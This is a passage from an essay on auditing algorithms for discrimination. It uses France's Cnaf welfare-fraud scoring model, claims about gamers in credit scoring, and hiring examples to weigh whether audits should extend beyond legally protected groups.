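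This doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because inspectors start at the top of a ranked list, where a modest difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference in their shares. For example, men are somewhat taller than women on average, but nearly all of the tallest 1 per cent of adults are men.

The number of checks therefore affects how unequal they are. Cnaf's working group expected single parents to be about half of the households checked if inspectors examined the top 1 per cent of scores, and 40 to 43 per cent if they examined the top 5 per cent. The group correctly regarded checking the top 5 per cent as less concentrated on the riskiest groups, but about four times as many single parents would be checked, roughly 276,000 (40 per cent of 690,000 households) instead of 69,000 (half of 138,000).

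The same figures help to separate the effect of sex from that of single parenthood. Single mothers were 14 per cent of households but 45 per cent of score-triggered checks, about three times their share. Single fathers were 1 per cent of households and 5 per cent of checks, a very rough comparison because of rounding, but still at least three times their share. The over-representation was therefore not specific to mothers. The model still harmed far more women than men because nearly all single parents on benefits are women, and that disparity is enough for a claim of indirect sex discrimination.

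People on the minimum income were also overrepresented, making up 13 per cent of recipients and 51 per cent of score-triggered checks. Single people from outside the EU made up 10.6 per cent of recipients and 31.8 per cent of these checks. Some people in these groups are also single parents, but the published shares don't show how much the groups overlap.

### Cnaf's defence and the court case

Fifteen organisations, led by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the model before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They argue that it breaches data protection law and discriminates directly and indirectly. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), and the group expected a hearing that spring. The claimants want the court to refer the case to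 the EU's Court of Justice.

Cnaf replies that the score only helps an inspector, who makes the decision. It also says that the model accounts for less than 1 per cent of all checks. That figure is accurate, but it makes the model's role look small because the 31.5 million checks include automatic comparisons of databases. The model accounts for 6.5 per cent of the 2.5 million checks in which an inspector asks for documents or meets the recipient.

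Cnaf mainly argues that income is relevant because many benefits depend on it. The payments most prone to error therefore go to people with low incomes, it says, and any model that predicts errors will reflect that. Its working group thought the only alternative was to choose households at random. The claimants answer that many overpayments result from honest mistakes caused by complicated rules, and that the state cannot make its rules hard to follow and then use the mistakes as a reason to investigate people.

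The claimants explain why single parents make more mistakes, but this doesn't make the prediction less accurate. Cnaf shows that the model finds a real difference in risk, but not that checks need to be so concentrated on single parents. Cnaf could cap the share of checks that fall on any one group, or combine scored checks with random ones, though it would then find somewhat fewer overpayments.

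France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who handles discrimination complaints, took a similar view in October 2025. The Defender accepted that protecting public money and fighting fraud were legitimate aims, but found that Cnaf had not given enough information to show that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Cnaf confirmed during an earlier investigation that it had never audited the model for bias. Its statistics department first produced figures comparing groups in October 2025, a year after the case began. Cnaf gave the results to its ethics committee, which includes some of the claimants, and those claimants submitted them to the court. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Cnaf then told the court that the study was not reliable. This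 objection is hard to accept without more explanation, because the study covers all recipients and gives the shares for the checks themselves.

In April 2026 Cnaf still presented the new model as its tool for targeting checks. In November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) began a separate case over the exchange of information between the police and welfare agencies. It cites a former inspector who said colleagues noted the number plates of cars outside a recipient's home and asked the police who owned them, to find out whether the recipient, usually a woman, really lived alone. La Quadrature is a party to the dispute, but the account gives an idea of what a high score can lead to.

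### Gamers and Chinese credit scores

The best-known example of harm to video gamers comes from China, where, according to Wachter, being labelled a video gamer can lower a person's social credit score. Wachter cites a 2019 article in *WIRED UK*.

The claim goes back at least to 2015, when Li Yingyun, technology director of Sesame Credit, told the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that someone who played video games for ten hours a day would count as idle. Li said that someone who often bought nappies was probably a parent and therefore more likely to be responsible.

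Sesame Credit was a commercial scoring programme run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It was separate from the government's social credit system, which consists largely of blacklists and records of whether people and companies obey the law. Li's remark is good evidence that somebody at Sesame thought gaming could be informative, but it doesn't establish whether gaming lowered anyone's score, by how much, or whether anyone lost a loan as a result. Sesame named the broad types of data it used, including behaviour and preferences, but did not publish how much weight each type carried.

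The example also involved playing for ten hours a day, which is far more than usual. Someone who plays that much may be unemployed, and a lender would presumably care about the unemployment.

In Li's other example, which is relevant to single parents, buying nappies counted in a person's favour. In Rotterdam, however, having children went with a higher risk score. A parent may be a good credit risk and also more likely to receive the wrong amount of benefit, so an auditor who finds that a cluster does badly in one system can't assume it does badly in another.

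### Advertisers, lenders and employers

The clearest uses of "gamer" as a category are in advertising. Google, for instance, lets advertisers target gamers. This is mostly harmless, though it could matter if an advertiser used the category to decide who sees ads for jobs or loans.

Some lenders that operate through phone apps have looked at which other apps a borrower has installed, and those may include games. Lenders can have this information without penalising people for it, and the evidence of actual harm to gamers is much weaker than the evidence of harm to single parents.

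Some employers seek out gamers. The US Army, for example, has run a competitive gaming team since 2018, partly to reach potential recruits. Practice at video games might also help applicants with game-based hiring tests, such as those made by pymetrics. An audit could find that gamers do better than others.

### Sex, age and gaming disorder

Whether the label "gamer" is a proxy for a protected ground depends on who it covers. In a 2024 survey by the Entertainment Software Association, the industry's US trade body, 46 per cent of players were women and the average age was 36. A label that covers anyone who plays on a phone would be a weak proxy for sex or age, but one limited to people who spend thirty hours a week on shooting games would probably cover mostly young men.

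Even a tool that uses the narrow gamer label could pass an ordinary audit. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool labels 200 of the men and 50 of the women as gamers. If it selects 10 per cent of gamers and 20 per cent of other applicants, it selects 18 per cent of men and 19.5 per cent of women overall.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
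| Men | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Women | 1,000 | 195 | 19.5% |
| Gamers | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 1,750 | 350 | 20% |

The impact ratio for men is 18/19.5, or 0.92, which is above the four-fifths threshold even though 80% of the gamers are men. The ratio for gamers is 0.5. It is also 0.5 among men alone and among women alone, so sex doesn't explain any of the gap.

Younger gamers could also try to use age discrimination law. The EU directive protects workers of any age, so a rule that mainly disadvantages people in their twenties needs a justification. The main US statute on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 or over.

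A smaller number of gamers might rely on disability law. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, in effect since 2022, includes gaming disorder. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite harmful consequences, normally for at least a year. It also requires significant impairment, for example at work or in education, so playing a lot does not qualify by itself.

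A diagnosis doesn't automatically make someone disabled in law. The EU's Court of Justice looks at whether a condition limits a person's working life in the long term, as it did in the case of the childminder with obesity, and severe gaming disorder could meet that test. A claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act is less promising because the Act expressly excludes compulsive gambling. It doesn't mention gaming, but an employer would surely argue that the two are similar.

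Disability law could therefore protect only a few gamers directly. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Stevens and colleagues estimated the prevalence of gaming disorder at about 3 per cent, or 2 per cent in the more rigorous studies. At 3 per cent, seven or eight of the 250 gamers in the example would have the disorder, and excluding them would hardly change the group's selection rate. But if one of the people with the disorder won a case and the employer stopped using the label, all 250 gamers would benefit.

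### The four criteria applied

By contrast, the slow scrollers in the hypothetical advertising segment described earlier could be an incomprehensible group. Anyone can understand slow scrolling, but not a boundary that software draws from combinations of speeds and pauses nobody could describe. Wachter (2022), in *Current discrimination laws failing to protect people from AI-generated unfair outcomes*, gives the example of loan applicants who lose out because they scroll too quickly.

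| Criterion | Single parents | Video gamers | Slow scrollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutability and choice | Largely met | Not met, except perhaps by people with gaming disorder | Not met in the usual sense, but artificially immutable |
| Relevance to the decision | Relevant to benefit errors, not to most jobs | Unproven for credit | Unknown |
| Historical disadvantage | Met | Not met | Not met |
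| Social salience | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Possible link to a protected ground | Sex, and family or marital status where listed | Sex, age, disability | Disability, age |

Single parenthood isn't immutable in the sense of being fixed at birth. Some single parents chose to raise a child alone, while others lost a partner or left a violent one. All of them could in theory stop being single parents by finding a new partner, but nobody should have to do that to avoid a fraud investigation. Single parenthood also lasts for years, although it usually ends when the children grow up.

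Single parents' historical disadvantage is easy to document. Between 1985 and 2010, recipients of a French allowance for single parents faced suspicions of hiding a partner or undeclared work, and a high score can lead to much the same suspicion today. Cnaf's own working group worried that publishing error rates for single parents would revive the old controversy about the allowance.

Gamers would probably fail Lippert-Rasmussen's test, which requires a group to matter across many settings. They have a recognisable identity, and Li's remark about idle people reflects a familiar stereotype, but few landlords, doctors or shopkeepers treat people differently for playing video games.

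### What an audit should check first

For single parents, an auditor should begin with sex, because almost everywhere in Europe women's share of the group determines whether indirect discrimination law applies. Where family or marital status is also a protected ground, the auditor can compare single parents directly with other households. The next step is to compare single mothers with single fathers, and both with couples who have similar incomes and benefits. In France, most of the gap remains after accounting for sex, but differences in income and benefits might explain much of it.

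Relevance is the deciding criterion for single parents, because they have a good case under the other three and the agency's defence rests on their higher rate of overpayments. An auditor can test that defence by comparing the results of the checks. If inspectors find overpayments in 60 per cent of the single parents they check and 60 per cent of the other households with similar scores, the scores are about equally reliable for both groups. If the figures are 40 and 60 per cent, the model overstates the risk for single parents. Equal figures would not settle whether it is proportionate for single parents to face so many of the checks.

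For gamers, an auditor should first find out whether the system uses gaming data and how it classifies someone as a gamer. If it does use gaming data, the auditor should check the category's make-up by sex and age, and then whether gaming still predicts the outcome in a model that already includes income and employment. Any remaining gap will mostly affect people with no protected ground to rely on. Relevance decides their case too, but here it is the gamers' best argument, because they have little claim under the other criteria. A lender that can't show that gaming improves its predictions has no good reason to use it.

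For slow scrollers, the auditor should first look for a link with disability, since people with tremors or poor eyesight may scroll slowly. If there is no link, the four criteria are of little help, because the auditor can't judge even relevance until someone has tested whether scrolling speed predicts anything. The auditor can still measure how many job ads slow scrollers missed.

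## Should the criteria for protection decide what is audited?

An auditor can count the job ads that slow scrollers miss, but some people would say that this isn't an auditor's job. Their argument is short:

1. The purpose of an audit is to detect unlawful discrimination.
2. Unequal treatment is unlawful discrimination only if it has a link to a protected ground.
3. So auditors need to compare only groups that share a protected ground, such as women or people of one ethnicity.

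The second premise describes most discrimination law accurately, though open-ended guarantees of equality go further. The premise about purpose is more doubtful. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an auditor may have to look at clusters that the law does not list to find unlawful discrimination.

### Reasons to keep to the list

Much of the case for closed lists also supports a narrow audit. An employer that knows which groups an auditor will compare can collect the right data from the start, and applicants can compare one employer's ratios with another's. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that naming a ground has symbolic value, since a legislature that lists sexual orientation publicly rejects hostility towards gay people. Closed lists also spare courts trivial cases, such as a challenge to a slight difference in tax between owners of two types of car.

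A longer audit could weaken that symbolic value. If an employer publishes fifty ratios, readers may overlook the one for Black applicants, and if a table lists race next to browser choice, they may conclude that the two matter equally. Auditing unlisted clusters also leaves less time for groups that have suffered far more.

Auditing many groups also takes a lot of data, because the auditor needs reliable information about each one, as *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) points out. An auditor needs roughly 1,500 people from a group to estimate a selection rate of about 20 per cent to within 2 percentage points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence. Five separate groups would take about 7,700 people, and a hundred would take about 154,000. The auditor needs fewer people when groups overlap, because one applicant can count as a browser user, a dog owner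 and a late sleeper. But neither a small employer nor an outsider who has to pay for every query to the model could check a hundred groups.

These are good reasons to require audits of a core list of grounds and to report those results separately, but they are weaker reasons to audit nothing else. Companies need predictability mainly because they can be liable for discrimination. Comparing applicants who use a particular browser with other applicants creates no new liability, though the result might embarrass the company.

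### Hidden proxies

One argument for narrow audits is that they can detect proxies. If a pattern in the data stands in for race, people of different races will get different results, but a comparison by race will show this only if it is fine enough.

Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in hiring data that did not show in the overall figures. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black people and 58.3 per cent of those from white people, an impact ratio of 0.90. The vendor, pymetrics, had looked at similar overall figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 per cent of those they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants. About 31 per cent of Black applicants had applied to at least one such position. The models used only data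 on how people played online games, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, so some patterns of play were probably still acting as proxies for race.

Race is a protected characteristic, and US guidelines already call for a comparison job by job. The example therefore supports more thorough audits by race, which a defender of narrow audits could accept. But auditors can't tell from the gap alone which patterns of play caused it, and the cause matters both to the employer and in court. Plaintiffs usually prove disparate impact with statistics, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains, and they can then point to a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the employer about as well and harm the group less. Finding one requires knowing which features produce the gap, and one way to learn this is to examine the clusters that do worst.

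*Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5 per cent of those registered with the agency and 49.8 per cent of those employers hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the audit also followed applicants through each stage, and found impact ratios of 0.76 in shortlisting for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The data contained nobody over 55, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the labour force. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this absence, because a group missing from the data has no selection rate.

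All of these findings concern sex or age, but the researchers found the shortlisting gaps by dividing the records by working hours and salary, which no discrimination statute in the case lists as protected grounds. An auditor who divided people only by the listed grounds would have missed the gaps.

Checking whether a cluster is a proxy can require sensitive data. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act lets companies use such data only as far as strictly necessary. They must also limit its re-use, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The necessity test also applies to systems that are not high-risk (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a narrow permission of this kind in January 2026 (National Law Review).

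A company could hardly satisfy these conditions by keeping everyone's ethnicity on file and checking thousands of clusters against it on the chance of finding a disparity. It would have a much stronger case for checking one cluster whose members had clearly fared badly. Sometimes it won't need individual data at all. Researchers auditing the Dutch student-grant formula estimated students' origins from government statistics. Where such estimates are possible, a company will struggle to argue that asking each person was strictly necessary. Article 4a doesn't restrict comparisons by sex or age, because neither is a special category of data.

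### Errors in the model

Many people who write about audits give them a wider purpose than the one in the first premise. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, describes an audit as formal assurance that algorithms are "legal, ethical, and safe". To give that assurance, an auditor has to look for people whom the model gets wrong, whether or not they share a protected ground. A clear example is the patients without a chest drain, whose collapsed lungs a model often missed.

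If these audits were left to companies as a form of quality control, some companies would have little reason to do them. A lender loses money when it misjudges a borrower who would have repaid, so it has its own reason to want an accurate model. But an employer with ten good applicants for every job loses very little by wrongly rejecting one of them, and has little reason to find out whether the rejected applicants have something in common.

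The records that an auditor uses to find errors can also contain errors. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. The police watch it more closely than others, so they record more crime there, and the higher figures lead them to send more officers. The same loop could start in a neighbourhood whose residents share no protected ground. Suppose 100 crimes a year take place in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police record 60 in one and 30 in the other. A model that predicts 60 and 30 will look perfectly accurate to an auditor who checks it against police records. The auditor would need another source, such as a survey of victims, to discover that both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

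An audit that checks only for errors would also miss an accurate model that treats people badly, such as the one behind the electricity deposit.

### Evidence for a new ground

Lists of protected grounds change. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that a century ago hardly anyone imagined same-sex partners claiming the same rights as other couples. They expect similar arguments over groups that now fall just outside the lists, such as people with little education, people on low incomes and people with obesity. Legislators deciding whether to protect such a group need to know how it fares.

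Measurement can come before protection, as it did for families with children in American housing law. In 1980 a survey for the federal housing department found that about a quarter of rental homes did not accept children. Eight years later Congress added familial status to the Fair Housing Act. The survey, though not the only cause, gave supporters of the change a national figure in place of a collection of complaints. They would not have had that figure if housing officials had measured only the grounds that the Act already listed.

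Landlords who put "no children" in an advertisement were easy to find. Discrimination by a model is harder to find and leads to even fewer complaints, because the people it rejects cannot see how it treats others.

By reporting on a group that nobody had noticed, an auditor who gathers evidence in this way may give it a name and a reputation. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue that technical work on fairness tends to ignore wider questions of power and data governance when it sorts people into demographic categories. The same concern applies to groups that discrimination law does not list. "Bad credit" became a label that landlords use, and the French benefits agency's own working group feared that publishing error rates for single parents would revive an old suspicion.

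An auditor can reduce the risk by reporting the rule instead of a type of person. "Applicants who used this browser" is less likely to become a lasting label than "low-effort applicants". The auditor can also give the results to a regulator first and consult some of the people concerned before publishing. Saying nothing also has a drawback, since people cannot object to their treatment as a group until somebody describes the group to them.

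### A semi-closed list with open justification

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius want countries to adopt a general ban on discrimination with a semi-closed list of protected grounds, which people could use directly against companies as well as public bodies. A customer who paid more because of a car brand could then challenge the price without first connecting the brand to ethnicity or sex. The company would have to justify the price much as it must in indirect discrimination cases today, and it would need stronger reasons the closer the ground was to those on the list.

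They prefer this to adding new grounds to closed lists or writing an equality law only for AI. They leave the justifications open because nobody could list in advance every acceptable reason for every use of a model, from predictive policing to online pricing. They would also keep the existing, more specific statutes. They concede that their proposal gives companies less certainty.

The list may offer less than they suggest. They object to a fully open list partly because companies might have to justify every distinction an algorithm makes, yet they conclude that an organisation "must be able to show a fair and reasonable justification" for all such distinctions. If a customer can challenge the use of car brands, which are nothing like sex or ethnicity, the list does little to keep cases out of court and mainly affects how strictly the court will examine them. That is still useful, because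 modest evidence would probably be enough to defend an employer's mild preference for applicants who use a particular browser, while a tool that marked people down for being poor would need much more.

The proposal would make wider audits more valuable, because people could act on the gaps that auditors found.

### Control, individuals and emergent discrimination

Wachter would regulate criteria that people cannot control, whatever group those criteria define. Answering her questions means establishing first what the criteria are, then whether people could change the characteristic, then whether anyone can fairly expect them to, and only then whether the company may use it. An audit can help with the first step, so it would be odd to delay the audit until the last question is answered.

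Zeiser proposes protecting individuals from disproportionate disadvantage. An auditor can detect such disadvantage only with records from many companies. Until someone links those records, comparing outcomes between groups within each company is the best available substitute.

Mann and Matzner begin with a gap in data protection law. A lender might learn from past borrowers' data that people with a certain browsing history, make of computer and taste in bands tend to repay late, and then apply this pattern to a new applicant. The applicant has rights over their own data, but the pattern came from other people's data. If the lender anonymised that data first, it can avoid many of the law's restrictions.

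Some scholars have responded with the idea of group privacy, which holds that people grouped together by a profile share an interest in how others profile them, and that their individual rights don't fully protect this interest. A right to group privacy would be hard to exercise, because someone would have to act for people who have never heard of one another. An auditor can partly fill that role, because comparing a cluster's outcomes with other people's doesn't require any member to come forward.

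Mann and Matzner call systematic disadvantage of this kind emergent discrimination. They argue that discrimination is not the same thing as error, and that people should sometimes decline to act on a difference even though it is real, as European insurers must with sex. This correctly answers a possible objection, that the model merely tracks real differences and anyone it misjudges is the victim of an ordinary mistake. But it doesn't identify which accurate distinctions are wrong, and Mann and Matzner accept that all profiling treats people differently.

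To narrow down the groups, Mann and Matzner turn to intersectional theory, which goes back to Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 argument that Black women can face discrimination that is more than the sum of racism and sexism. Crenshaw also warned that such discrimination is hard to prove statistically, because the data may not exist or the group may be too small. Both problems are worse for a cluster defined by dozens of features. Mann and Matzner borrow four aims from the legal scholar Sandra Fredman: redressing disadvantage, countering stigma and violence, giving people a voice, and changing the structures that exclude them. They think all of these except countering stigma and violence carry over easily to new groups. In practice, this would mean that anybody could contest an algorithmic decision, whatever group they are in, and that the people affected would have a say in the system's design.

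They draw on postcolonial theory's concern with power to ask whether a new category helps keep already marginalised people out of sight. They are thinking of borders, where states profile migrants who often have little legal protection. In one example, a security system repeatedly selects the same group of travellers for extra screening, which takes up their time and makes them look suspicious.

These ideas are most useful for border control, policing and welfare, where an auditor can ask who has held power over whom. They are less useful for the browser's users, who have no shared history of exclusion, and they provide no threshold for when a gap is too large. Mann and Matzner call for audits to find out when and why emergent discrimination happens, but they expect more from political oversight and from laws governing the data that profilers may use.

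### What a company may do about a gap

American employers have a particular reason to worry about what an audit finds, because they risk a disparate-impact claim if they leave a racial gap alone and a disparate-treatment claim if they close it by treating applicants differently according to race. Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the candidates who had done best were nearly all white. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

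Unlisted clusters are easier to deal with because Title VII has no rule against raising the scores of people who use a certain browser. But if an employer chose the browser because most of its users are women, a rejected man could argue that the adjustment was really about sex. The safer remedy is usually to change the tool for everyone before using it again, for example by removing browser data. *Ricci* allows employers to consider fairness while designing a test.

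A different problem arises if the company decides which clusters the auditor will examine, because it can hide a low selection rate by choosing a broader group. In the hiring example, the tool selected 12 of the browser's 150 users, or 8 per cent. Suppose the employer reports instead on "users of less common browsers", which adds 350 people, of whom the tool selected 91. The tool selected 103 of the 500 applicants in this larger group, or 20.6 per cent, and 97 of the remaining 500, or 19.4 per cent. The employer can truthfully report that the tool selected users of less common browsers at a slightly higher rate than other applicants.

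The company should therefore not draw the boundaries. An independent auditor or a regulator could draw them, record them before seeing any outcomes, and publish a list of every comparison, including the uninteresting ones. The full list also makes it easier to correct for the number of tests.

### Ranking unlisted clusters

Since the supply of possible clusters is endless, an auditor who goes beyond the list needs some way to choose. The ranking proposed here is a synthesis of the legal criteria and the objections to them. It isn't settled doctrine, no court or regulator has adopted it, and reasonable people could weigh its parts differently. It uses six features:

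- Stakes are what a bad result costs one person. Work, credit, housing, education and healthcare come well ahead of most advertising.
- Size covers both how many people are in the cluster and how much worse they do.
- Persistence is how long the same people go on losing out, which Khaitan's idea of abiding disadvantage makes central.
- Lack of control is high if people don't know about the criterion or can't do anything about it.
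- A weak causal link means that the characteristic does little to bring about the outcome the company cares about.
- Repetition is the number of organisations that use the same model or the same data, which is the main concern of Creel and Hellman (2021) in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*.

Historical disadvantage and social salience are left out because most groups with a strong claim on those grounds are already in the compulsory core. Poor people are the main exception in many countries, and an auditor could reasonably give them top priority.

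Stakes make more sense as an entry condition than as one of several scores to add up. If the auditor added up points for each feature, a huge, permanent cluster that nobody could leave might rank first even if its members missed only advertisements for dog food. Among clusters with high enough stakes, the auditor can estimate the total harm from size, persistence and repetition. The auditor can then choose between clusters with similar totals by considering lack of control and a weak causal link, because these affect how hard it would be for the company to justify the gap.

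The auditor can assess much of what the criteria for protection cover before looking at any outcomes. The stakes are usually obvious, the records show how many people share a feature, and the vendor knows how many customers it has. The size of the gap and most of the evidence about persistence come later, but a provisional ranking of clusters is enough to choose, say, five for proper testing. Five tests need only a mild correction for false alarms.

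Ranking by total harm disadvantages small groups, such as the ten rejected applicants from one village, who would never reach the top five. An auditor could set aside time to read the files of a few small clusters whose members lost something important.

The people affected may also disagree with the auditor about what is important. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that audits and regulation concentrate on a few high-stakes uses and on the size of disparities, and have neglected to look for unexpected harms. The study samples everyday activities and examines whether the area of life and the size of a disparity match people's own priorities. Until there is good evidence on this, an auditor should ask some of the people concerned before deciding what to audit first.

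### The ranking applied to the browser cluster

The table compares the browser's users with two other clusters: drivers at addresses such as 83A and the slow scrollers in the hypothetical advertising segment.

| Feature | Browser users | Drivers at lettered addresses | Slow scrollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A job | €105 a year in one reported case | Seeing some job ads |
| Size | 150 of 1,000 applicants, a large gap | Unknown | Unknown |
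| Persistence | Until they switch or the tool changes | Until they move or the insurer changes its prices | Two weeks |
| Lack of control | High while the criterion is secret | Fairly high, since moving is expensive | High |
| Causal link | None obvious | Weak, perhaps through parking | None obvious |
| Repetition | Depends on how many employers use the tool | 3 of 31 insurers in 2015 | Depends on how many advertisers use the segment |

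The browser's users easily meet the entry condition. At this one employer, the tool selected 12 of them, 18 fewer than the 30 it would have selected at the overall rate of 20 per cent.

Repeated rejection could matter more than anything else. If the same people applied to ten employers with the same selection rates, and each employer decided independently, about 43 per cent of the browser's users would be rejected by all ten (0.92 to the power of ten), compared with 8 per cent of everyone else. If the employers shared a tool, repeated rejection would probably be more common in both groups. So the auditor should begin by asking the vendor how many employers use the tool and whether it collects browser data for all of them.

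Even if only one employer is involved, the browser's users should rank above the drivers, who lose a modest sum and can turn to one of the many insurers that ignore the letter. They should also rank above the slow scrollers, unless the advertising system covers so many vacancies that someone could miss out on a job by spending two weeks outside its audience. The browser's users would move down if it turned out that the employer tells applicants about the criterion, since most of them could then switch in a few minutes. They would also move down if the employer had good evidence that the browser predicts who will do the work well, although people whose employer controls their computer would still have much the same complaint.

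If the cluster stays in the audit, the auditor should check whether blind people who depend on a screen reader are over-represented in it, because that could make the gap unlawful. The auditor should also rerun the tool without the browser data, which takes little effort and needs no sensitive data. If the gap shrinks and the tool identifies good employees as reliably as before, the employer has no reason to keep using the browser data.
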